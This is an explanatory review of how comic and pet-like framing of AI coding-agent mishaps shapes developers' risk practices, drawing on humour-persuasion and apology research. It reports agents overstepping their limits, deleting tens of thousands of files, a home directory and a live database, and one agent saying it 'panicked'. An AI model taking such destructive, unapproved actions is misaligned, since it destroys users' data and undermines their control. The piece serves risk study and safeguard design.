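# How comic framing of AI agent mishaps shapes developers' risk practices

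## Background: coding agents, their permissions and jokes about their mistakes

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by itself, which includes running commands and changing files as well as writing code. Use of these agents has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) notes that 31% of developers reported using them in the 2025 Stack Overflow Developer Survey, and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Agents sometimes cause accidental harm, such as deleting live data, without any attacker being involved. Other developers often hear about these mishaps as funny stories. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA reported one such case in *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). A developer said that in September 2026 Anthropic's agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 of his working files, then told him to stop and read because it had broken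 something. Reddit users laughed at the message and blamed the developer.

Whether joking about agents' mistakes affects safety is an open question. Jokes about a clumsy agent may lead developers to underrate systematic risks, which recur across users because they come from common ways of setting up agents, permissions and infrastructure. But they may also prompt developers to make backups, tighten permissions and isolate their agents.

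### From a request to a deletion

A developer can ask a coding agent to "fix the failing tests" without specifying any commands. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent may then run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. A language model chooses each step based on the previous result, and a long task can involve dozens of steps. The software around the model executes them, and it can run anything the developer could run from the command line.

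Suppose files left over from an earlier run are causing the errors, and the agent's next step is to delete the folder that holds them. On Linux or a Mac, it would typically run `rm -rf` followed by the folder's location, which deletes the folder and its contents without moving them to a recycle bin. If the location is wrong, the command deletes whatever is at that location instead.

A permission prompt is an agent's request for the user's approval before it takes an action. In the "Manual" mode described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A proposed deletion would appear on the screen, and a developer who reads its location could refuse it. One of the 18 practitioners whom Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen an agent ask to delete the C drive, normally the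 main disk of a Windows computer. This practitioner usually asks why and, if the deletion makes sense, does it by hand. Another interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without reading them closely. Researchers call this decline in attention approval fatigue, and it can make prompts ineffective as a safeguard.

Auto-approval lets an agent take some or all actions without asking the user. Some variants remove more protection than others. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode runs `rm` inside the working folder without a prompt, so the user may not get a chance to stop a mistaken deletion there. In "auto" mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic warns that this mode reduces prompts "but does not guarantee safety".

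A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Prompts and auto-approval determine whether a command runs, and a sandbox limits the damage it can do. OpenAI's agent Codex uses both. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its default local sandbox allows writing only in the current workspace and keeps the network off, so a command would be unable to delete files elsewhere on the disk or reach a remote database. The agent can still change or delete files inside the workspace, except in a few protected places such as the folder where Git, the standard version-control system, keeps a project's history. Sandboxes are also relevant to prompt fatigue. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents boundaries set in advance as a way to reduce constant permission prompts.

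A backup makes a deletion recoverable but does not prevent it. Some built-in features look like backups but cover less than a user might expect. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, and the user can rewind to that state, but Anthropic cautions that rewinding does not undo changes made by shell commands such as `rm`. It also cannot restore a remote database. In these cases, the developer has to recover committed files from Git or use a separate copy that the command could not reach.

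### Comic framing, pet-like framing and the target of the joke

Comic framing means telling a mishap so that its funny side is the point of the story, whether that is the apology, the absurd error or the user's folly. The same event can be told with or without it, as coverage of an AI coding agent that deleted 48,000 files shows. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) builds its headline around the agent's apology and adds the summary line "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees" (FAFO is slang for courting trouble and getting it). TechRadar also covered the event as a "terrifying warning" in *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The headline of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives only the technical cause (a junction is a Windows folder that points to another location).

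Pet-like framing means speaking of an agent as an endearing creature to be named, fed, trained or forgiven. It often overlaps with comic framing, but people can also talk this way about an agent that has never broken anything. Not every metaphor of care is pet-like. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who "babysits" most of an agent's actions, where the word expresses irritation at the extra work rather than affection.

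Jokes about mishaps also differ in whom they make ridiculous, and the target matters because it carries a suggestion about the cause.

- **The agent.** In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the headline pairs the loss of a developer's files with the reply "Sorry, typo". The comedy lies in the mismatch between the damage and the excuse, and the implied cause is a blundering model.
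- **The user.** "FAFO" puts the fault with the person who let the agent loose. A bot that summarises Reddit threads drew the same verdict from the September discussion, as InternetUA recounts: the developer had ignored basic development practice.
- **The vendor.** Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* comes close to this type. Its headline adds that Anthropic's own safety system had switched the session to an older model before the error, so the irony falls on the company.

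Only jokes that mock the vendor draw attention directly to the default settings that other users share. Readers who laugh at the user can conclude that careful people are safe, and those who laugh at the model can conclude that the next version will fix the problem.

Research on programmers' humour gives some reason to expect the first two targets to be popular. For *What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024), Kuutila, Rantala and colleagues collected 139,718 posts from the Reddit forum r/ProgrammerHumor and labelled 800 of them using three classical theories of humour. Superiority theory holds that people laugh at someone they regard as inferior. Incongruity theory holds that they laugh when events clash with their expectations in a way that isn't threatening, and relief theory that they laugh to release tension. Posts that fitted superiority and incongruity scored highest. However, small changes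 of wording could change the label. Mocking a badly written bug report counted as superiority, while describing having written one counted as relief. A developer who confesses to a deletion and a crowd that jeers at it may therefore be making different kinds of joke about the same event. The evidence is thin, because the best statistical model explained only 10% of the variation in scores and the posts end in November 2022, before coding agents were in common use.

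### An early worry, and the chain it implies

The concern that funny failures disarm people is older than coding agents. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) sorted AI failures by their consequences, the human intention behind them, how preventable they were and when in development they arose. They remarked that casual observers would take some failures for "cute behaviour rather than failures". One of their examples is a robot with a smiling face on the International Space Station that stopped obeying astronauts. They wrote that comparisons with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, were so irresistible that they obscured the real risk of a computer failure in a critical environment. They described other results, such as a text generator's weird descriptions of Bitcoin, as "so funny as to be equally disarming".

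When a user told Apple's assistant Siri "Call me an ambulance", it began to address the user as "ambulance". Scott and Yampolskiy classified this joke under physical consequences for an individual, along with deaths caused by industrial robots. They also described a second kind of cuteness, similar to a parent's pride in a clever child, in people's reactions to programs that win games by exploiting loopholes. They found this kind more worrying because it shows how inventive such systems can be. Scott and Yampolskiy illustrated their observations with anecdotes but did not measure what observers thought, and the observers they had in mind were not developers choosing settings for a tool.

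For comic framing to change what developers do, several things have to happen in order:

1. A mishap occurs, and someone notices it.
2. Someone tells it, as a joke, a warning or a technical report.
3. Other developers come across the telling.
4. They form a view of how serious the event was, and of who or what caused it: the model, the user, the tool's defaults or the infrastructure. This judgement of cause is called attribution.
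5. They change their practice, or leave it as it was.

Severity and attribution can pull apart. A developer may think a deletion catastrophic, blame it entirely on a careless stranger and change nothing.

One prediction is trivialisation, in which a humorous message makes its subject seem less serious or less in need of action. Incongruity theory would explain this effect, because it holds that people do not feel threatened by a clash they find funny. If the prediction is right, developers who read about a mishap as a joke should judge it less serious, and be less likely to add a safeguard, than developers who read a dry account of the same facts.

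The rival prediction is that developers learn from the jokes. People remember funny stories and pass them on, so a joke about a vanished home folder may reach developers who would never open an incident report. *With Great Humor Comes Great Developer Engagement* (2023) lends this some plausibility by describing humour as a source of community among colleagues, though it also calls for research on how prevalent memes are in software engineering. If the prediction is right, developers who encounter comic stories should remember the danger better and use more safeguards than they otherwise would.

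Both predictions can be right because they concern different comparisons. Suppose a dry warning reaches 1,000 developers and moves 10% of them to act, while a joke reaches 50,000 and moves 1%. The joke is a tenth as effective per reader, but it changes the practice of 500 developers, while the warning changes the practice of 100. An experiment that shows every participant one message can detect the joke's weaker effect per reader but not its wider reach, which is the main argument for the joke.

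### What "underrating" has to be measured against

Developers who fear accidental deletion less after a series of jokes about agents' mistakes may not be underestimating the risk, because they may have overestimated it before. To show that their new estimate is too low, researchers need to know how often agents cause losses under a given set-up and how large those losses are.

Counting stories about agent failures does not show how common each kind of failure is. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for failures in delegated work. They found 6,623 instances and sorted them into 23 categories. They then asked 73 experienced users to recall a failure unaided, and afterwards showed each of them scenarios for five categories and asked whether they had experienced them. How often a category appeared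 on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many people had experienced it, with a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 means an identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation between unaided recall and experience was −0.06. For instance, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology by the agent had experienced it, but no participant had named it from memory.

These figures are rough. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, and with 23 categories the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Participants also reported whether a failure had ever happened to them, not how often it happened per task. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that a stream of anecdotes shows how common failures are. The participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice, so these may be the least likely to become stories.

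Some risks never lead to an incident that people can recount. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), whose title refers to the public catalogue of known software flaws, describes three developers on one team who had switched off approval for their agents' individual commands because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials that could reach live company databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from those databases. Both tables were temporary, and the developers had meant to discard them. The company lost nothing, so a benchmark built only from losses would score the team as safe, but no safeguard in the set-up would have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one. The paper presents the case as an anonymised vignette and does not estimate how common such arrangements are.

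As of early December 2026, no known study has followed developers from hearing a comic account of an agent's mistake to changing their practices. The closest is a survey by Wu and colleagues, who asked 203 developers whether they knew of security or privacy incidents and other concerning practices involving agents, and how often they approved agents' actions without close review. The survey relates awareness to behaviour at a single point in time, but doesn't cover how the developers had heard of the incidents or whether the accounts were humorous.

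## Experiments on humour in warnings and safety campaigns

Researchers in marketing and health communication have run experiments on humour in messages about real dangers, such as drunk driving and hurricanes. They randomly assign people to see either a funny message or a serious one, then ask them how serious the danger is and what they intend to do about it. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from one group having more people who enjoy jokes. No similar experiments on jokes about coding agents are known.

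The results conflict. Some experiments show trivialisation and others show no difference, while the largest pooled analysis gives humour a slight advantage.

### Why a joke might weaken a warning

According to benign violation theory, people find something funny when they judge it to be wrong and all right at the same time. *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016), a doctoral dissertation in marketing, illustrates this with a popular video of cats knocking over toddlers. The attack is a violation, but it is benign because no child gets hurt, and the video would stop being funny if the cats injured the children. An older account, arousal-safety theory, similarly holds that people laugh when something stirs them up and they then judge it safe or inconsequential.

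Both theories link laughter to a judgement of harmlessness, but that link alone doesn't show that jokes trivialise harm. Developers may laugh at a stranger's deleted folder because they already think the loss is minor. A joke trivialises the loss only if it makes them think the loss is less serious than they did before.

Humour could weaken a warning through message discounting, in which people take a joke as a sign that they need not take the underlying message seriously. Schiro distinguishes two versions of this idea. In the first, any attempt at humour has this effect, so a joke that falls flat does as much damage as a good one. In the second, people infer from their own amusement that the matter can't be serious, so the funniest messages do the most damage.

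Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007), whose work Schiro describes, had people listen to either stand-up comedy or serious commentary on issues such as gun control and drug legalisation. The two were about equally persuasive at first, but the researchers found partial evidence that the comedy had become more persuasive a week later. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect, in which people remember the message but forget their reason for discounting it. If jokes about agents worked this way, a developer might laugh at an agent's deletion and start thinking about backups a week later.

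Models of fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves, help to show where a joke could interfere. In protection motivation theory, people weigh up both a threat and their possible responses to it. Applied to a coding agent, the components are:

- **Severity.** How bad would it be to lose this folder or database?
- **Vulnerability.** Could it happen with my set-up?
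- **Response efficacy.** Would a sandbox or a backup prevent the loss or repair it?
- **Self-efficacy.** Could I set one up correctly?
- **Cost.** How much would it slow me down?

People also find reasons to play down a threat when they enjoy the risky behaviour. A developer who likes letting an agent work unattended has a motive to think deletions happen only to other people.

In the extended parallel process model, which Witte published in 1992, people judge the threat first and then the safeguard. People who perceive no threat never consider the safeguard. People who feel threatened but see no workable response tend to manage their fear instead of the danger, for example by telling themselves that it won't happen to them.

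A joke could therefore do harm by making the threat seem too small to think about. It could also help by keeping fear low enough for people to face the problem, and Schiro cites several researchers who argue that humour combined with a fear appeal does this. She also cites two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) in which self-efficacy was the most important predictor of a constructive response. Many jokes about mishaps do little to build self-efficacy, whether or not they trivialise the threat. "FAFO", for example, conveys that the user took a risk but doesn't explain how to configure a sandbox.

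### Funny and serious announcements on the same topic

McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015), in *Not a Problem*, tested whether humour trivialises social issues, using matched pairs of public service announcements, one funny and one serious, on the same issue. The funny announcement about drunk driving compares it to kicking a sleeping grizzly bear. In the serious one, a mother and child cry as police tell them that the father has died. People who saw the funny version judged the issue less important to solve.

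The announcements in each pair shared a topic but told different stories, so they differed in more than humour. A film about a bereaved family may raise concern about drunk driving by showing its consequences, while a funny film about a bear leaves them out. Part of the gap could come from what the funny announcements omitted rather than from their humour.

For their second study, McGraw and colleagues worked with a non-profit organisation that wanted to improve young adults' knowledge of sexual health. The funny announcements prompted fewer people to search for health information than a serious version did. This result is particularly informative because the study measured what people did, whereas most experiments in this field measure only what people say they intend to do. The equivalent for a developer would be opening the documentation on sandboxes after reading about a deletion, which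 is a smaller step than switching a sandbox on.

Schiro then ran four studies for her dissertation. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the severity of the problem and their intention to act, with higher scores meaning more concern or a stronger intention.

| Study | People analysed | What Schiro compared | Severity: funny v. other | Intention: funny v. other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 online participants | Funny v. other videos on ten issues | 5.29 v. 5.32 | 3.78 v. 3.65 |
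| 2 | 235 online participants | Funny v. serious posters on texting while driving | 5.66 v. 5.66 | 4.19 v. 4.48 |
| 3 | 178 undergraduates | One poster, after listing funny v. only serious aspects | 5.94 v. 6.22 | 4.79 v. 5.40 |
| 4 | 81 undergraduates | Funny v. heart-warming videos on ten issues | 5.03 v. 5.55 | 3.14 v. 3.50 |

Only two of the eight differences stand out from chance: intention in study 3 and, barely, severity in study 4.

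Study 1 is the strongest evidence against the simple view that humour trivialises problems, because Schiro used the same 20 videos she had helped assemble for *Not a Problem*. The funny videos were clearly funnier, scoring 4.93 against 1.88, but people who watched them thought the problems were just as serious. They also felt no less vulnerable and no less able to do something about the problems.

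Schiro argues that humour has two effects that cancel out. People liked the funny videos more (5.11 against 4.45), and people who liked a video more were also more persuaded by it. When she adjusted for liking, the funny videos scored slightly lower on severity (5.19 against 5.43). On this account, the joke does trivialise the problem, but people's greater liking for the video makes up for it. This only works if people find the joke funny, since participants who rated a funny video below about 2.7 out of 7 for humour liked it less than people typically liked the other videos.

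The adjustment needs to be interpreted with caution because Schiro did not control how much anyone liked a video. Someone who already cares about pet adoption may like any film about it and also rate the problem as serious, even if liking the film did not change their view. Schiro also acknowledges that people may find a video funnier because they already think its subject is harmless.

For study 2, Schiro made the funny and serious versions much more alike. Every poster showed a large tombstone engraved with a driver's last text message, such as "#YOLO" (you only live once) on the funny ones and "Be there soon" on the serious ones. People liked the two kinds about equally, so greater liking for the funny posters could not have masked a trivialising effect. Even so, severity ratings were identical to two decimal places, which Schiro found surprising. But the funny posters were only mildly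 amusing, averaging 3.23 out of 7, so the study was a weak test of what a very funny poster would do.

### One poster, considered as funny or as serious

Study 3 comes closest to testing comic framing, because everyone saw the same poster and Schiro varied only how they thought about it. She recruited 186 undergraduates and excluded eight who failed an attention check. Participants viewed the "#YOLO" tombstone poster and listed eight reasons for liking or disliking it. Then some listed four reasons why it was serious, some listed four reasons why it was funny, and the rest listed two of each.

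Afterwards she offered them information about phone apps that discourage texting while driving. Of those who had listed only serious reasons, 68% chose to learn more, compared with 49% of the other two groups combined. If the three groups were equal in size, that 19-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, so the true effect could be very large or quite small.

The effect also didn't extend to everything she measured. When she invited participants to sign a pledge against texting while driving, 31% of the serious group and 33% of the others signed. Among those who chose to read about the apps, the groups spent about the same time on the page and clicked on a similar number of descriptions. Even taken at face value, the result is about whether people start looking for a solution, and there was no sign that they looked less carefully once they had started.

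A more basic problem is that listing funny reasons hardly made the poster seem funnier. Participants who did so rated it 3.24 for humour, against 2.70 among those who listed serious reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. But they liked the poster less and found it more offensive. They may have resented having to explain why a dead driver's last words were funny. Schiro suspected this, called her conclusions from the study "tentative at best" and advised other researchers to abandon this way of manipulating humour. The 68% and 49% figures are therefore poor evidence that humour itself discourages people from seeking safeguards.

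In study 4 she compared the same ten funny videos with heart-warming ones, such as one about a man who doesn't drink and drive and so lives to care for his puppy. An earlier test had suggested that people liked the two sets equally. This time the funny videos did lead to lower severity ratings. Cheerfulness probably doesn't explain this, since the heart-warming videos made people happier. However, participants in the main study did not find the funny videos reliably funnier than the heart-warming ones, and they thought them less well made. The study also had only 81 people spread across 20 videos, so the result is suggestive at most.

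### How large the effects are

Schiro combined the results of her studies and found no reliable overall difference between funny advertisements and others. Using humour had a correlation of −.04 with perceived severity and −.06 with intention to act. The plausible range for intention was −.13 to .01, so her data are consistent with a small harmful effect or, at most, a very small helpful one.

*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 89 studies of humour and persuasion from various fields. Humour correlated positively with persuasion overall (.13), knowledge (.23), attitudes (.12) and the intention to act (.09).

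If equal numbers of people see a funny message and a serious one, and half of all of them are persuaded, a correlation of .13 means that about 56 or 57 in every 100 people in the funny group are persuaded, compared with 43 or 44 in the serious group. This gap is 13 percentage points, and it would be 9 points for intention and 23 for knowledge. But a correlation of .13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people, and someone picked at random from the serious group would be more persuaded than someone picked at random from the funny group about 43% of the time.

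The averages are evidence against the idea that humour generally weakens a message. They are weaker evidence about warnings, because a joke that helps to sell a product may not help to prevent an accident. Schiro points out that safety and charity campaigns usually try to persuade people to do something harder than buy a product, with benefits that arrive much later or go to someone else. Safeguards for coding agents are similar, because a developer has to set them up and put up with interruptions now, but may never see the deletion they prevent.

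The stronger result for knowledge gives some support to the prediction that developers learn from jokes, but what they learn depends on what the joke contains. Schiro cites several studies in which people remembered the joke in an advertisement and forgot the product or the serious message. This is less of a problem for jokes about agents, because the danger is usually the joke itself. Anyone retelling the story of a vanished home folder has to mention the loss. It is easier to leave out the details that would help someone else avoid it, such as which permission was switched on.

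Walter and colleagues also found that persuasion rose with the intensity of humour up to a point, then fell. If this holds for accounts of agent mishaps, a mildly funny incident report should persuade more than either a humourless one or one full of jokes, and the most widely shared posts may be funnier than is ideal for a warning. They found no support for a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. The delayed benefit that Nabi and colleagues partly observed is therefore a weak basis for expecting developers to remember the lesson after they have forgotten the joke.

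### The zombie campaign: more readers, weaker intentions

A US government campaign shows that a joke can spread much further than ordinary safety advice. In May 2011 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, published *Preparedness 101*, a blog post on how to prepare for a zombie apocalypse. Khan (2011) used the zombies to introduce ordinary emergency advice, including what to pack in an emergency kit and where a family should meet.

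The page had been receiving about 80 views an hour. According to the National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015), the average rose to about 30,000 an hour, and the blog had more than 2.3 million views within a week. The campaign was cheap and reached groups that the agency had previously found difficult to reach.

In *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* (2015), Fraustino and Ma examined how such a message affects readers. They randomly assigned university students to read the zombie post or the same post with natural disasters in place of zombies. Students who read about zombies were less likely to say they would get a kit, make a plan, be prepared or look for more information.

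The substitution changed more than the humour. The serious version described disasters that could happen to the students, while students who saw the zombie version had to connect it to real disasters themselves. Zombies may have lowered the students' sense of vulnerability, a factor in protection motivation theory, because zombies don't exist. Most jokes about coding agents don't have this problem, because the agent, the command and the missing files are real.

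Whether the campaign succeeded depends on its purpose. Its manager told Fraustino and Ma that the aim was to raise awareness among new audiences, and the traffic shows that it did. But in *Going Viral*, a CDC presentation about the results, Silver (2012) described a campaign designed to encourage people to make emergency plans and evacuation kits, and page views can't show whether anyone did.

With roughly 375 times as many views per hour, the zombie post could have led more households to prepare than a serious post, even if it persuaded a far smaller share of its readers. This holds only if the joke makes readers more likely to prepare. The National Communication Association article suggests that exposure may have reduced some young adults' already low intentions, but the experiment can't establish this because it had no group that read nothing. The students who read about zombies may have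 become more willing to prepare, but less so than those who read about floods.

All four of Schiro's studies have the same gap, since they compare a joke with a serious message rather than with no message. This matters for jokes about agents because many developers who see a joke about a deletion would never have read a serious report of it. Evidence that a joke works less well than a warning therefore does not show that the joke makes anyone more complacent.

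A newer review, *Humor in Social Media Health Communication* (Hu, Ngai and Koon, 2026), supports the advantage in reach. It covered 32 studies of humorous health messages from professionals and organisations. Of the 19 studies that examined audience engagement, such as likes, comments and shares, 18 found that humour increased it. The exception examined videos about depression and anxiety from 65 health organisations, where humour was associated with fewer likes. The review did not combine the results into a single figure because the studies differed too much in topic, method and audience.

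### When the joke itself causes resistance

Jokes can also backfire by provoking reactance, the anger and negative thoughts that arise when people feel a message is restricting their freedom to choose. Someone who reacts this way may reject good advice because of how it was given. Humour might reduce reactance by making the message feel less forceful, or increase it by making people feel insulted.

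*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) reports an April 2021 experiment with 190 people in the United States who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19. Each saw a supposed CDC post on Twitter that encouraged vaccination in either polite or forceful terms. Some versions included a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine. Other versions replaced the joke with a plain sentence about the vaccine's effectiveness.

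*Two Sides of the Same Quip* reports that the joke had opposing effects on reactance. People who found the post funnier felt less reactance, and this was associated with a better opinion of vaccination. But the joke also increased reactance in a way that its funniness did not explain, and this was associated with a worse opinion. The estimated effects on opinion through these two routes were 0.09 and −0.16 on a seven-point scale. The researchers concluded that the joke's effect on reactance did more harm than good, although these figures imply a tiny net effect on attitudes. They suspected that the joke made the CDC look flippant or disrespectful towards people with doubts.

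Research on science communication has found a similar pattern. Frank and colleagues (2025) tested satirical posts about science and posts that gave human traits to non-human things. People who were amused thought better of the source, but apart from the effect of amusement, the humour made the source seem less likeable and less legitimate.

In the vaccine experiment, the joke appeared to come from an official body that people may have expected to be serious. A developer who jokes about losing their own files has no such authority to protect and isn't telling anyone what to do. A vendor that makes light of a deletion by its own agent would be closer to the CDC. The vaccine joke was also meant to calm people's worries, whereas a warning about coding agents usually has to make people worry.

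### From health campaigns to jokes among developers

Almost all of this evidence comes from campaigns that professionals designed for the general public. Hu and colleagues excluded humour that ordinary users had created for entertainment or social commentary, a category that includes most jokes about agent mishaps. Several differences between such jokes and professional campaigns could change the result, and not all in the same direction.

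Developers have more at stake and more background knowledge than most people who see a health advertisement. Walter and colleagues found that humour related to the message worked better on people who were highly involved with the subject, which suggests that jokes about deletions suit people who use the same tools. In *A qualitative study exploring Malaysian women’s preferences for authority or emotional appeals*, some participants disliked humorous messages about breast cancer screening because they couldn't see how the joke related to the subject. Several also felt that the humour made light of a serious matter and gave them less reason to act. Most developers should understand how a joke about `rm -rf` relates to the risk, but their expertise may not stop the joke from making that risk seem less serious.

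Spontaneous jokes often lack the kind of instruction that designed campaigns normally include, such as to sign a pledge or pack a kit, although someone may supply one in the replies. People's belief in their own ability to act matters a great deal in fear-appeal research, so a joke could have a different effect when a reply explains how to restrict an agent's permissions than it would alone. None of the experiments described here tested the two cases separately.

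Participants in these studies also typically saw one message and answered questions shortly afterwards, whereas a developer may see jokes about agents every week for months. Repeated exposure could make the danger more familiar and easier to remember, or make deletions seem like a normal part of working with agents. The effects of a single viewing don't show which is more likely.

The target of the joke may matter too. Ridiculing a foolish user may reassure careful readers, but it might also be an effective deterrent. Schiro describes research by Pechmann and colleagues (2003) on 194 anti-smoking advertisements aimed at adolescents. Advertisements that presented smoking as a social risk worked better than those that presented it as a physical one. The young participants thought the physical dangers wouldn't happen to them, but they did not think themselves immune to disapproval. Schiro therefore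 suggests that teasing could make a problem seem more serious instead of trivialising it. A developer might likewise set up backups more from fear of being laughed at on Reddit than from fear of losing files. This is speculation from anti-smoking advertisements for adolescents to the behaviour of adults at work, and embarrassment could just as easily persuade people to keep quiet about their own accidents.

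Schiro cites studies of ordinary people complaining about something that went wrong for them. Those who complained humorously received less sympathy and less help putting things right than those who complained seriously, because the joke made the problem seem harmless. A developer who posts a joke about losing files may therefore attract a large audience but make it less likely that anyone, including the vendor, treats the loss as something to fix.

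## Experiments on cute, human-like and apologetic machines

Jokes about a deletion usually come from other people after the event, but the agent itself can also be endearing, and its user works with it every day. Vendors give agents names and friendly voices, and some add animated pets. Agents also apologise fluently when something goes wrong. Researchers in marketing and human-computer interaction have run experiments on how such features change people's reactions to a machine.

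Three outcomes are easy to confuse: users may forgive the product, meaning they feel less angry and keep using it; they may judge the risk of using it to be low; or they may leave safeguards off. A developer can forgive an agent for deleting a folder and still move it into a sandbox, or be furious, switch to a rival agent and give it the same permissions. Most of the experiments are about forgiveness, and their participants were customers or members of the public.

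### Whether people forgive a cute assistant more

In *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied failures by AI assistants in tourism and hospitality. Across three studies with seven laboratory experiments, they varied the cuteness of an assistant's appearance, voice and language. Customers were more tolerant of a failure when the assistant was cute.

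The researchers traced this tolerance to tenderness towards the assistant and to how well people expected it to perform. Tenderness could lead a developer to excuse an agent without changing any belief about what it might do next. Expectations, however, affect how closely people supervise. Someone who expects little of a cute agent may forgive its mistakes but also watch it carefully, while someone who expects a lot may treat a mistake as a one-off and stop watching. Tolerance alone therefore doesn't show whether a user has become less careful.

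Lv and colleagues also found that the severity of the failure and time pressure limited the effect. Two other experiments tested customer-service chatbots that "acted cute", either by being whimsical or by imitating the babyish traits that make people feel protective towards infants. Both styles calmed customers after a product or service had failed, but less so when the failure was severe. The babyish style lost less of its effect in those cases. The whimsical style worked better for men and for people who were anxious about technology, while the babyish style worked better for women and for people without that anxiety.

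This limit matters because losing the only copy of a database is much worse than most failures a hotel guest will meet. A charming apology is unlikely to soothe a developer who has just lost a month of work. But the same command may do little harm if the developer has a backup. Cuteness can soften reactions most when a deletion is recoverable, even though such a deletion can expose the same weakness in the agent's permissions as a permanent one. People who only read about a mishap may also be easier to soothe than the victim, since they lost nothing themselves.

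Users must also notice a failure before they can forgive it. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a type of agent failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may teach users what to look for, or people who missed a failure may have reported never experiencing one.

Mittal and colleagues describe research by Pochampally and colleagues, who found that people often regretted delegating a task when the agent went beyond what they had authorised, even if they rated the final output as successful. Such regret could lead to tighter permissions even when no data has been lost.

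### Which apologies people prefer

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of apology from chatbots based on language models. The rote apology was a bare "I'm sorry" followed by a correction. The explanatory apology added the cause of the error, and the empathic apology focused on the harm to the user.

The study recruited 195 people online and analysed the answers of 162, excluding a pilot group and people who failed attention checks or gave poor responses. Participants read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot making a mistake. It gives her a confusing time for a reservation, invents an academic reference, or suggests nursing and teaching as careers, which she suspects it would not have suggested to a boy. For each mistake, participants saw the chatbot's apologies two at a time and chose the one they preferred.

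Overall, participants preferred the explanatory apology to the empathic one, and both to the rote one. The order was the same for the reservation. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology to both others. The explanatory version cited stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, which some participants took as an excuse. For the invented reference, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

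About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation. An explanation can also help a developer prevent the next mishap, for example by identifying the wrong folder or the setting that let the command run without approval. The chatbot's explanation for inventing the reference was less useful. It explained that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time, which is also true of its correct answers and gives the user little to change.

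The experiment has an important limit when applied to deleted data, because Ashktorab and colleagues deliberately chose errors that the chatbot could repair. Every conversation ended with a successful correction and a satisfied Alice. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file can't end the conversation that way. Participants also had to choose between two apologies, so the results show which one they preferred but not whether either would have made them forgive the chatbot.

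Other questions came closer to measuring caution. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the reservation error than after the bias or the invented reference. When explaining their reactions to the invented reference, about 15% mentioned changing how they would use the chatbot, compared with 9% for the reservation error. These questions were about the errors, not the apologies, so they don't show whether a good apology makes people less cautious.

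### What "I panicked" might do to trust and blame

Coding agents sometimes confess to mistakes in language that sounds more human than a plain apology. In *Rethinking Autonomy*, Navneet and Chandra (2025) discuss an agent from the coding platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database, then said it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic error in judgment". They argue that such statements mislead developers into seeing human understanding or emotion in the agent, which may lead them to trust it too much and give it too much control. They recommend that designers of coding tools minimize human-like cues. They did not test this argument on developers.

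The simplest version of the claim about trust is doubtful. A colleague who admitted to panicking and wiping a database would normally lose access to it. Many people also seem able to read human-like language without taking it literally. Participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study rated chatbots an average of 2.39 out of 7 on qualities such as consciousness, intentions and emotions. Those who saw less agency in chatbots were more likely to prefer the empathic apology.

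A more plausible version is that the confession repairs trust the mishap damaged. Ashktorab and colleagues cite Kim and Song's finding that human-like agents restored trust better when they attributed a mistake to themselves, while machine-like agents did better when they blamed something external.

This finding also bears on attribution, where Navneet and Chandra's concern is stronger. The causes they list include an experimental tool with direct access to live systems, excessive permissions and no requirement for a person to approve critical operations. Another agent with the same access could have done the same damage. "I panicked" suggests instead that the cause was a momentary state inside the agent. As with jokes that mock the model, readers may then wait for a better version instead of checking what their own agents can reach. If Kim and Song's result applies to coding agents, the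 confessions that best restore trust may also draw attention away from permissions.

The main argument for an agent admitting a mistake immediately is that it can speed up recovery. If the agent reports right away which folder it has deleted, the developer can stop the session and keep other programs from writing over the lost data. The message in the September 2026 case told the developer to stop and read, which Reddit users found funny but which may also have made it useful.

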